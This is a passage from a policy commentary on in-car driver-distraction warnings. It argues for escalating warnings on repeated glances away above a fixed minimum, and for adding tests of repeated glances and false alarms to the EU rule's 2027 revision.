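But a uniform warning is the same for a driver who looks down once an hour and one who looks down every ten seconds. It will probably seem needless to the first driver and do too little for the second, who may respond to each warning and then carry on, as many of the Tesla drivers did. A fixed warning also cannot adjust for a junction ahead, where looking down for even two seconds may be too long.

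Adapting warnings to repeated lapses is easier to justify than adapting them to a driver's inferred mental state, because the car can count looks away more reliably than it can detect daydreaming, and the driver can understand why the second warning was louder. No experiment has yet shown that adapting to lapses produces fewer crashes than a well-designed fixed warning, so requiring elaborate personalisation would be premature.

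A fixed limit that cars may tighten but never relax is a sensible compromise. It guarantees every driver a minimum level of protection and lets carmakers respond to persistent distraction. The EU rule already works this way, but its limits are generous and its test doesn't cover repeated glances away from the road or false alarms. The revision due by July 2027 could add both to the test by having drivers look down several times in quick succession and by counting how often the car beeps during an hour of careful driving.
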